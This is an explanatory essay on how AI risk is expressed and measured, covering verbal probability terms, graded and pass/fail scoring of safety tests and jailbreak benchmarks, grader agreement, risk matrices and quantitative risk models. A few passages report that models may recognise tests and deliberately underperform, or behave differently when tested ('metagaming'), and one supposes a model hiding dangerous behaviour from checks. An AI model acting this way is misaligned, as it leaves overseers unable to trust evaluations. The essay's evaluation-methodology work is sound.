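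People who misread a word rarely know it, so a lack of objections doesn't show that they understood. Kent's official learned of the misunderstanding only because he happened to ask. Yet Verma, Howgego and Padma quote an IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, who saw no reason to change the IPCC's wording because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to it.

### How much accuracy the words lose

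Even if every reader knew the official ranges, a scale with a few terms would still lose some of what the forecaster knew. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured this loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 percentage forecasts from 1,832 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They divided the probability scale into bands, moved each forecast to the middle of its band, and calculated how much this increased the Brier score, which is the average squared error. The table gives the mean increase in error.

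| Forecasters | Official US scale, 7 bands | 7 equal bands | 3 equal bands | 2 equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Three bands represent low, moderate and high confidence, while two bands represent phrases such as "we judge", which suggest only that something is probably true. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year of the tournament. Their percentage losses from rounding forecasts to these bands look very large partly because their original errors were so small. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that does not happen, the penalty is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 16.7%, the middle of the lowest of three bands, raises the penalty to about 0.028, or 70 times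 as much. A few such questions can dominate a mean. With two bands, the superforecasters' mean loss was 562% and their median loss was 142%.

Using the official seven-term scale reduced accuracy very little for most forecasters, so the case for finer numbers depends on who is forecasting. Friedman and colleagues estimate that the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability bands. Using their simplest regression, they estimate about four for a typical forecaster outside that group. Brief training in probability and working in a team both increased the number. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill.

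The results were also mixed for low probabilities. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. That was true of superforecasters, whose median error on predictions below about 14% rose by 32% when the predictions were rounded to seven equal bands. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding lowered the median error by 0.5% but raised the mean by 3.4%. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to an event that then happens receives a heavy penalty, so rounding up to 7% reduces the penalty for overconfidence.

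### What a bare number can get wrong

The main official objection to numbers is that readers will think them more rigorous than they are. Friedman and colleagues quote the US National Intelligence Council, which wrote in 2007 that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The rounding study doesn't address this objection, because it measured how accurate forecasts were, not how readers interpreted them. The 2009 experiment gives the objection some indirect support. Volunteers who saw a narrow range beside "very unlikely" gave ranges 12 points wide on average, compared with 20 points for those who saw the official range. So readers respond to the precision of a printed range, which is useful if the evidence justifies that precision but misleading otherwise.

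Words for probability can also sound encouraging or discouraging. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. Kent worried about the opposite error, writing that calling an important event with a 30% chance "improbable" probably sounds more negative than the analyst intends. A writer who chooses between "a fair chance" and "improbable" for the same 30% is partly advising the reader what to do.

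Numbers do not remove this effect entirely. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that people take a 10% chance of dying more negatively than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both figures. Readers also cannot tell from a single percentage how well the forecaster understands the subject. Kent's unmodified "possible" gave some indication of this, as does a separate statement of confidence. But readers and writers often confuse likelihood with confidence. The US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election defined a full set of likelihood terms, yet its key judgements used only confidence levels such as "high confidence", so readers had to guess the probabilities.

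### Standard terms for AI safety

In *AIS terminology proposal* (2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Egg Syntax urged AI safety researchers to adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in writing for the public. Egg Syntax argued that the terms have lasted thirty years in a controversial field and that a vocabulary shared across fields is useful in itself. Egg Syntax would still use plain numbers in many cases, and wanted standard meanings only for when a writer prefers words. A commenter pointed to the British government's scale, whose bands do not overlap. Egg Syntax leaned towards the IPCC's overlapping bands, because researchers more often want to say that something is at least 66% likely than that it is between 56% and 70% likely.

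The experiments on the IPCC's terms weaken the first argument, because the public has not learned what the terms mean despite their long use. But the experiments support another suggestion from the discussion, to put the range in brackets after the term each time instead of relying on a table of definitions. This is close to the format that worked best for Budescu and his colleagues.

Egg Syntax acknowledges that AI safety sometimes deals with probabilities too extreme for the IPCC's terms. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 1% down to zero, and the US scale stops at 1%. An IPCC author could use the same term for a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance of an event that would kill a million people, although the expected deaths would be 10,000 in the first case and one in the second. More adjectives would probably not help much, because the median volunteer could not tell "very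 unlikely" from "unlikely" without numbers. Egg Syntax suggests that numerical ranges become more important at such extremes. Readers can at least learn the order of magnitude from a range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000".

It is unclear whether anyone can estimate such a range for an AI catastrophe. The tournament's forecasters predicted events an average of 76 days before the questions closed and could learn from the outcomes. Only the best of them clearly benefited from fine distinctions near zero. These limits are a reason for developers to publish wide ranges, but they do not justify using a word that readers may take to mean 17% or 33%.

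Budescu and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that people interpret probability words differently depending on how serious the event is, and who thought this might lead the public to *underestimate* climate risks. The pull towards 50% would make readers overestimate a small risk. For a catastrophe the two effects could work against each other, so we can't learn how the public reads "very low risk" simply by applying a standard correction to the climate results.

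A probability is also of limited use if the event is vaguely defined. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define the event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it. In their example, readers may agree on the probability of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation and still disagree about which changes would count as large and abrupt. An AI developer following this advice would specify what counts as a catastrophe, how much the model must contribute to it, and by what date it must happen.

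## Should a model's behaviour in a safety test be scored pass or fail, or by degree?

A developer that rates a model's overall risk "low" relies partly on results from many separate tests. Anthropic's November 2026 guidance, *Building strong safety evaluations*, explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests someone built. In such a test, evaluators send the model a request and judge whether its response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. They can record that judgement as a pass or fail, or as a score with several degrees. Pass or fail results are easier to count but lose some of the information in a graded score.

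### Rates and rubrics

A pass-or-fail test produces the share of cases that a grader judges harmful. In tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, researchers call this share the attack success rate. The grader may be a person, a simple program or another language model. Some early studies counted every response except an explicit refusal as a successful attack.

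Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that this exaggerated the danger, because many of the responses were vague or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 forbidden requests and an automated grader. In its main version, the grader is a language model that follows a rubric, meaning written scoring instructions. It decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. These ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1 and combined:

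$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0. A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores 0.5, the average of its converted ratings of 0.75 and 0.25. To check the grader, the researchers had five people rate 1,361 responses and treated the median human rating as correct. The table compares four automated graders with the human ratings on the scale from 0 to 1. Bias is the average amount by which a grader scored too high, and error is the average gap in either direction.

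| Grader | Type of score | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | Pass or fail | 0.484 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4 Judge | By degree | 0.208 | 0.262 |
| HarmBench | Pass or fail | 0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | By degree | 0.012 | 0.077 |

Souly and colleagues criticise pass-or-fail scoring for ignoring differences in how useful a response is. But HarmBench, which gives only two verdicts, was nearly as accurate as StrongREJECT and much more accurate than GPT-4 Judge, which scores by degree. A finer scale evidently doesn't make a grader accurate if the grader measures the wrong thing. StrongREJECT's finer scale may have helped with responses that people rated above zero, where its error was 0.196 and HarmBench's was 0.239, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

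The StrongREJECT formula also has no term for the severity of the harm, so complete answers about a petty crime and a violent one can both score 1. It gives convincing answers higher scores, even though they can be wrong. Like the Amazon study, it averages ordinal ratings as if their steps were equal.

Rubrics are still a common way to assess open-ended answers, where objective criteria are hard to define, according to NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies. As a compromise, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, recommends splitting a broad concept into several dimensions and scoring each as a pass or a fail. For a question about a drug dose, a grader could check separately whether the dose is right and whether the response warns of an overdose. Two graders are more likely to agree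 on each of these than on whether the whole response deserves a 3 or a 4, and the number of passes is still a graded measure. Anthropic also wants tests to include cases of different severity, so that evaluators can report results for each level.

A rate also depends on what counts as one case. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic fails an entire simulated conversation if the model gives an inappropriate response at any point. This makes sense if one bad response can cause harm, but it means longer conversations fail more often. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with 10 responses fails about 10% of the time and one with 50 fails about 39% of the time.

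Attack success rates have the same problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates usually give the share of requests that led to at least one harmful response, and that studies differ in how many responses they allow per request. In one published comparison, the rates were 89% and 31%, but the first allowed 392 responses per request and the second allowed one. The two rates do not measure the same thing, because a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

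### What an average or a cut-off hides

Suppose evaluators send the same 100 prompts to two models and score each response from 0 to 1. Model A gives 10 responses that score 1, Model B gives 50 that score 0.2, and all the other responses score 0.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of responses at or above 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| Share of responses at or above 0.1 | 10% | 50% |

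The models tie on average, but A looks worse with a cut-off at 0.5 and B looks much worse with a cut-off at 0.1. Which model is more dangerous depends on how harm increases with the score. Using the average to measure harm assumes that five responses at 0.2 do as much damage as one at 1. If harm rises with the square of the score, because incomplete instructions are nearly useless, A does five times as much harm as B (10 units against 2). If harm rises with the square root, because even a slightly bad response can hurt someone in distress, B does more than twice as much harm as A (about 22 units against 10).

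An evaluator can avoid hiding this by publishing the whole distribution of scores. If a decision needs a single cut-off, the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results, since otherwise a developer could pick a cut-off that favours its model. The choice of grader can matter just as much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8% from three automated graders on the same requests and models.

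### Agreement between graders

When two graders disagree this much, at least one of them is wrong or they are applying different definitions. Simple percentage agreement can conceal such a problem, because graders who find most responses harmless will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two graders each mark 10 of 100 responses as harmful, with only 5 in common. They agree on the 5 responses that both marked and the 85 that neither did, or 90 in total. If each had marked 10% at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of responses. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, despite the 90% agreement.

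In its basic form, kappa compares two graders and treats all disagreements alike. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, even if some ratings are missing. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is better suited to graded scores because it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5, though the analyst has to decide how much bigger.

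A median of several ratings can't replace a measure of agreement between raters. Five people who rate a response 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 have the same median as five who all rate it 3, but the first group disagrees widely. An agreement rate can also be hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. Business Standard reports that on TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark for judging proposals for AI safety research, the tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. That rate would give a kappa of 0.2 if chance agreement were 50%, but 0.5 if it were 20%.

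Language models are cheap and fast graders, but they make systematic errors. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that they may favour longer responses or models from their own developer, and may rate a response as safe because it contains a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. Two graders with the same bias can agree and both be wrong. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance therefore recommends comparing automated graders with human experts and publishing how closely they agree, using a grader other than the model under test, and reading a sample of the transcripts by hand.

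Even a grader with a known overall accuracy can make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues express the average rate a grader will report as

$$\text{reported rate} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate of harmful responses, $t$ is the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each. It reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if it catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, while for the second model the figures are 90% and 30%.

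False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, a grader that catches 90% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag about 5.9% of all responses on average. An evaluator who knows both error rates can use them to calculate the true rate, but needs to check them separately for each model because they depend on the kind of responses the model gives.

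### Error bars

Sampling also adds error, because a test includes only some of the requests that evaluators could have used. If a model fails on 10 of 100 independent requests, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from 4% to 16%. With 100 failures in 1,000 requests, the interval narrows to between 8% and 12%. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. Even 1,000 requests can miss rare failures, since a model that fails on none of them could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

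Graded scores sometimes give narrower intervals for the same number of requests. In the example, models A and B both average 0.10, but A's interval is about 0.04 to 0.16 and B's is about 0.08 to 0.12, because B's scores vary less. Neither interval accounts for a biased grader or a badly chosen set of requests. Running the same 100 requests many times reduces the effect of randomness in a model's responses, but it does not make the requests more typical of real use.

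### Why a test rate is not a risk

An exact rate can measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the abstract quality it is meant to, such as safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and any two graders would agree perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

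A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals, but it could fail to direct someone in a crisis to help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as writing that declining to engage with such a person "is, itself, a failure". The company recommends measuring both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals. These need separate scores because a model could reduce one by increasing the other.

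Sometimes the requests in a test poorly represent what it is meant to cover. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from an earlier study. They judged that complying with one would clearly violate the developer's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on this set is weak evidence of harm. Results can also depend on the question format, such as multiple-choice or open-ended.

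How much this matters depends on the claim being made. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion claim, such as "model A gave ten useful answers to these 100 forbidden requests", needs only accurate grading, but a construct claim, such as "model A is unsafe", also needs evidence that the requests, scoring and test conditions represent what safety means in real use.

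Test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects that it is being tested. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that they could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about how a test works, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Evaluators therefore can't correct for suspicion simply by adding a few percentage points to the failure rate. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, which suggests that such a test may be more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often they misbehave.

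A failure rate would not measure how many people make dangerous requests or what happens after the model responds, even if it held in real use. A model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of a million dangerous requests gives 1,000 harmful responses, while one that does so for 10% of a thousand gives 100. Most such responses may lead to no injury, because the user lacks the intention, skill or materials to act on them. For this reason, Ho and Berg do not regard existing biology tests as strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The tests arguably omit important physical obstacles, and Ho and Berg think trials with people doing physical work are probably needed to fill the gap.

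Developers rarely explain how a score supports a conclusion about danger. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a LessWrong post, criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this, whose models often get seemingly strong results on tests of dangerous capabilities. The biology results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, show why the explanation matters. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model seems to save experts a lot of time, but the resulting plans still seem hard to carry out. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not reach the company's second biology threshold, but he wants to know what higher score would have counted as reaching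 it.

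## What goes wrong when ratings are combined?

To turn a failure rate from a safety test into a risk rating, evaluators have to combine it with judgements about the later steps towards harm and how severe the harm would be. If those judgements are expressed as words or levels, the usual ways of combining them can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

### How a matrix reverses a ranking

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood levels along one side and severity levels along the other. The cell where the two levels meet gives a risk rating, often a colour from green to red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that national and international standards helped matrices spread to fields as different as terrorism analysis and highway construction, although little rigorous research had tested whether they improve decisions.

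Even a two-by-two matrix has the main problems. In the matrix below, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and each axis has two equal bands. A severity of 1 is the worst possible loss.

| | Severity up to 0.5 | Severity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood above 0.5 | Medium | High |
| Likelihood up to 0.5 | Low | Medium |

A risk with a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45 counts as low, and its expected loss is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. A risk with a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.10 counts as medium, but its expected loss is 0.051, about a quarter as much. A team that starts with the highest ratings would deal with the smaller risk first.

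The matrix also can't rank two risks with the same rating, even if one is many times larger. Cox calls this range compression and finds that, when two hazards are picked at random, a typical matrix seldom gives a clear and correct ranking, perhaps for fewer than one pair in ten.

Matrices do worst when more likely harms are less severe. Suppose each risk's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. Risks with a likelihood between 0.25 and 0.5 are then rated "low", and their expected losses run from 0.125 to about 0.141. All the others are rated "medium", although their expected losses are below 0.125. Whenever two of these risks have different ratings, the one with the smaller expected loss gets the higher rating, so tossing a coin would work better. Cox says matrices can be "worse than useless" for such risks. In his exposition *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk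 management* (Eight to Late, 2009), Kailash Awati calls this pattern quite common. It would also fit an AI system that often makes small mistakes and very rarely causes a disaster.

Readers also make mistakes when they use a risk matrix. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a study in which members of the public used a matrix to decide which of two risks was worse according to the numbers. They got 7 of 18 comparisons right with one design, fewer than the 9 expected from guessing, and 11 right with another.

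### What a consistent matrix requires

Cox asked what a matrix would need in order to agree with expected loss at least roughly. Awati explains his three conditions:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom category.
- **Betweenness:** a small rise in likelihood and severity can't move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top one.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same rating, at least in the top and bottom categories.

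On a graph of likelihood against severity, points with the same expected loss form a downward-sloping curve, which cuts across cells because their borders are horizontal or vertical. The third condition therefore has to make an exception for the middle categories. For the same reason, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. If it did, some points in the green cell would lie above a curve through the middle of that edge and some points in the red cell would lie below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones.

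The small matrix above meets the first condition, since no low risk has an expected loss above 0.25 and no high risk has one below it. But it fails the second, because a risk that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 on both axes jumps from low to high.

Cox proved that a matrix meeting all three conditions must have only green cells in its left column and bottom row, and no red cells in the next column or row. A three-colour matrix with three levels on each axis can therefore have only one design, with five green cells, three yellow cells and one red cell in the top right corner.

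That design can rate a possible catastrophe below a risk with a much smaller expected loss. If the three bands are equal, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green, with an expected loss of 0.30. A risk with a likelihood and severity of 0.34 each is yellow, although its expected loss is only about 0.12. Cox's conditions ensure that every red risk has a higher expected loss than every green one, but they don't prevent reversals that involve yellow. Bands that widen by a constant factor can represent rare events better, but curves of equal expected loss still cut across the cells.

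### Multiplying ordinal scores

Some methods replace the table with arithmetic. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the 1940s, lists the ways a system can fail and gives each a risk priority number. *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Akula, Salehfar and Behzadirafi, 2022) applies it to an electricity grid. Assessors rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number.

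These ratings are ordinal, so a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4, and multiplying them gives a number with no defined meaning. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", yet multiplication seems plausible once numerals replace the words. The choice of numerals then affects the result. Lowering a rating from 2 to 1 halves the product, while lowering it from 10 to 9 reduces the product by a tenth, although each change is one step on the scale.

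Multiplication also produces many ties. The 1,000 possible combinations of three ratings give only 120 different products. In the grid analysis, a communication failure rated 6, 5 and 8 ties with a transformer breakdown rated 6, 4 and 10, because both products are 240. Akula and colleagues propose a fuzzy version of the method partly to separate such cases.

Krisper gives an example in which multiplying ratings reverses a ranking. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every half-year. On four-level scales, the car gets 2 for the size of the leak and 3 for its frequency, so its score is 6. The plane gets 4 and 1, so its score is 4. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100, an arithmetic error that understates the problem.)

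Adding risk levels is legitimate if each one stands for a quantity ten times larger than the one before. Suppose likelihood levels 1, 2 and 3 stand for chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and severity levels 1, 2 and 3 stand for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. Any likelihood level and severity level that add up to 4 then give one expected death. Multiplying the levels would score two of these equal risks as 3 and the other as 4. Adding works because the levels are logarithms, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original quantities. But if each level covers a tenfold band instead of a single value, risks with the same total can still differ by a factor of almost 100.

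### Chains of "unlikely" events

Arguments about AI risk often describe a chain of events, such as someone deciding to misuse a model, getting past its safeguards, and causing serious harm. Suppose an evaluator calls each of these three events "unlikely" in the IPCC's sense, meaning a probability of up to 33%. If the events are independent, the probability that all three happen is at most 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 3.6%. If they are not independent, it can be as high as 33%, because the three events might always occur together. In both cases it could also be as low as zero, since "unlikely" has no lower limit.

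| What the evaluator wants to know | If the events are independent | With any kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether three "unlikely" events all happen | 0–3.6% | 0–33% |
| Whether at least one of three "unlikely" events happens | 0–70% | 0–99% |
| Whether three "likely" events (66% or more) all happen | 29–100% | 0–100% |

The last row matters for safety arguments that need several claims to be true at once. Three claims can each be 66% likely even when they can't all be true together.

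The general rule for a chain doesn't require independence:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the probability of B if A has already happened. An evaluator who judges each event separately and then multiplies the probabilities leaves out this condition. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) includes it by breaking misuse into the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone does. It also tells assessors to consider dependencies between the steps.

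Multiplying failure rates as if checks were independent can greatly underestimate risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model can hide dangerous behaviour from all three checks used to detect it. If it can't, each check still misses the behaviour 5% of the time, independently of the others. Overall, each check fails about 10% of the time, and multiplying the three rates gives about 0.1%. The actual chance that all three fail is about 5%, roughly 50 times as high.

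An evaluator who has only verbal ratings can safely conclude only that a chain of steps is no more likely than its least likely step, so a chain of three "unlikely" steps can be rated "unlikely". To rate it "very unlikely", the evaluator needs evidence about how likely the later steps are once the earlier ones have happened. The upper limit doesn't apply to Anthropic's August 2026 decomposition, because one of the terms it multiplies is an expected harm, not a probability.

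Alternative pathways create the opposite problem because any one of them may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are eight independent pathways and each has a probability of 10%, the most that "very unlikely" allows on the IPCC scale. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. An assessor could correctly call every pathway "very unlikely" even though a catastrophe is more likely than not.

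### Matrices and scores for AI in 2025 and 2026

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows developers to state a risk as a single qualitative score, such as "moderate", or as a matrix entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. It also allows a matrix with numerical ranges for probability and impact, which avoids much of the ambiguity.

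The chipmaker NVIDIA uses a formula. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how its staff score each hazard from 1 to 64:

$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability})$$

Frequency is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for harder-to-detect and less predictable hazards. The first bracket is supposed to measure severity but leaves out the amount of harm. The sudden, permanent loss of one unimportant file would get the maximum of 4, while a gradual, intermittent harm to millions of people would get 1.5. The document's example also gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49, which the formula can't produce, since the highest possible score is 64 and the next highest is 48.

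Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact score for a single risk provides little insight, and consider comparisons between models and risks far more valuable. But those comparisons depend on the arbitrary numbers assigned to each level. A hazard with a high probability and the lowest value on every other term scores 4, while one with a very low probability and the highest values elsewhere scores 16. If the four probability levels were numbered 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instead, the first hazard would score 1,000 and the second still 16.

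Wisakanto and colleagues avoid this by defining their levels numerically. They adapt a method from nuclear power and aerospace, and use a table to convert nine likelihood levels and six severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The resulting risk levels still overlap. The table below uses the lowest likelihood and number of deaths in each band.

| Lowest likelihood | Lowest number of deaths | Expected deaths | Risk level |
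|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 700 | 70 | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 million | 5,000 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 8 |

Two risks at level 7 can therefore differ by a factor of about 70, and one of them can exceed a risk at level 8. The severity levels also cover harms other than deaths, and the risk levels are not meant to measure expected deaths directly. But someone who sees only "7" and "8" cannot notice the reversal. The overall result is the highest level of any scenario. This stops minor risks from diluting a major one, but it gives a system with fifty scenarios at level 7 the same overall result as a system with one. The assessment also includes a count of scenarios in each cell, so a careful reader can tell these two systems apart.

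Companies that use AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) have similar tools. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts FMEA to rank agents' failures by severity, probability and exposure. According to its *Risk assessment methodologies*, the software company ServiceNow calculates scores from likelihood, impact and the effectiveness of controls, then combines them into one figure for each AI asset.

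These schemes can all give very different risks the same score. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can also compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests defining severity levels by numbers, such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths. This would help assessors agree on which level applies, but it would not by itself make the combined ratings consistent, as the overlap in Wisakanto and colleagues' levels shows.

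### Why people still use them

The best argument for matrices and scores is that they take little effort. An organisation that monitors many AI agents may find more anomalies than its staff can investigate. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* argues that, without priorities, analysts spend as much effort on minor anomalies as on critical failures. A rough ranking can be good enough to decide what to examine first, especially if someone soon takes a closer look. The paper's system also triggers human review for levels L1 and L2 based on severity, which reduces the risk that a serious failure will be ranked low because it is improbable.

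A matrix can also help a group record disagreements and keep its discussion on track. If one expert calls an event "likely" and another "unlikely", the group can ask why, and the answer may be more useful than the final rating. Wisakanto and colleagues build on this by having assessors estimate separately, compare their assumptions when the estimates differ widely, and write down their reasons. They prefer broad bands to point probabilities for unprecedented events because the evidence rarely supports an exact figure.

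Krisper recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods, in which analysts give a range or distribution for each factor and a computer simulates many combinations. This removes the meaningless arithmetic but doesn't supply missing evidence. Suppose an analyst guesses that each of three conditional probabilities is 10%, but each could reasonably be from 3% to 30%. The product is 0.1%, but it could be anywhere from 0.0027% to 2.7%, a thousandfold range. Publishing only the 0.1% would hide the guesswork at least as much as a verbal rating would. Krisper accepts that a quantitative model can also omit an important factor, and that its threshold for acceptable risk is arbitrary too.

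Numbers let other people check how the analyst combined them and what happens if an input changes. A matrix can offer some of this if its users publish the inputs along with the rating. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites Kaplan and Garrick's (1981) definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. If a risk register keeps these parts separate, a later analyst can replace "unlikely" with a better estimate and recalculate the risk, which is impossible if the register keeps only a combined score such as 48.

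## How are numerical probabilities of harm from AI produced, and can they be trusted?

There are too few recorded cases of serious harm from AI to calculate its probability from past data, as insurers do for car accidents. Analysts instead split the harm into parts and ask experts to estimate each one, or ask forecasters for the probability of the whole outcome. SaferAI, a research organisation, has used the first approach for cyberattacks. Estimates of the probability of human extinction usually come directly from forecasters.

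### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

SaferAI's researchers object that AI developers set thresholds for what a model can do, rather than for the resulting harm, which is what matters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps for estimating harm from a model's capabilities. The goal is to support statements such as "if a model scores above a certain level on a test, expected damage will very probably exceed $1 billion a year." A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It gives the most detail on ransomware attacks against small businesses, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment.

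The first step is to choose scenarios. In cybersecurity, combining types of attacker, target and method gives hundreds of possibilities. The researchers removed those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to change much with AI. The remaining nine range from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's best cyber unit. This selection favours attacks that have happened before, so it could miss an entirely new kind.

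In step two, the researchers split each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate:

$$\text{expected yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attacks per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

They split the probability of success further into stages, using a standard catalogue of 14 aims that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. An attack succeeds only if every relevant stage does. Experts estimate the probability of each stage assuming the previous one has succeeded, so the estimates can be multiplied to give the probability that the whole attack succeeds. Individual stages are easier to estimate, but the list can leave out a route that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole.

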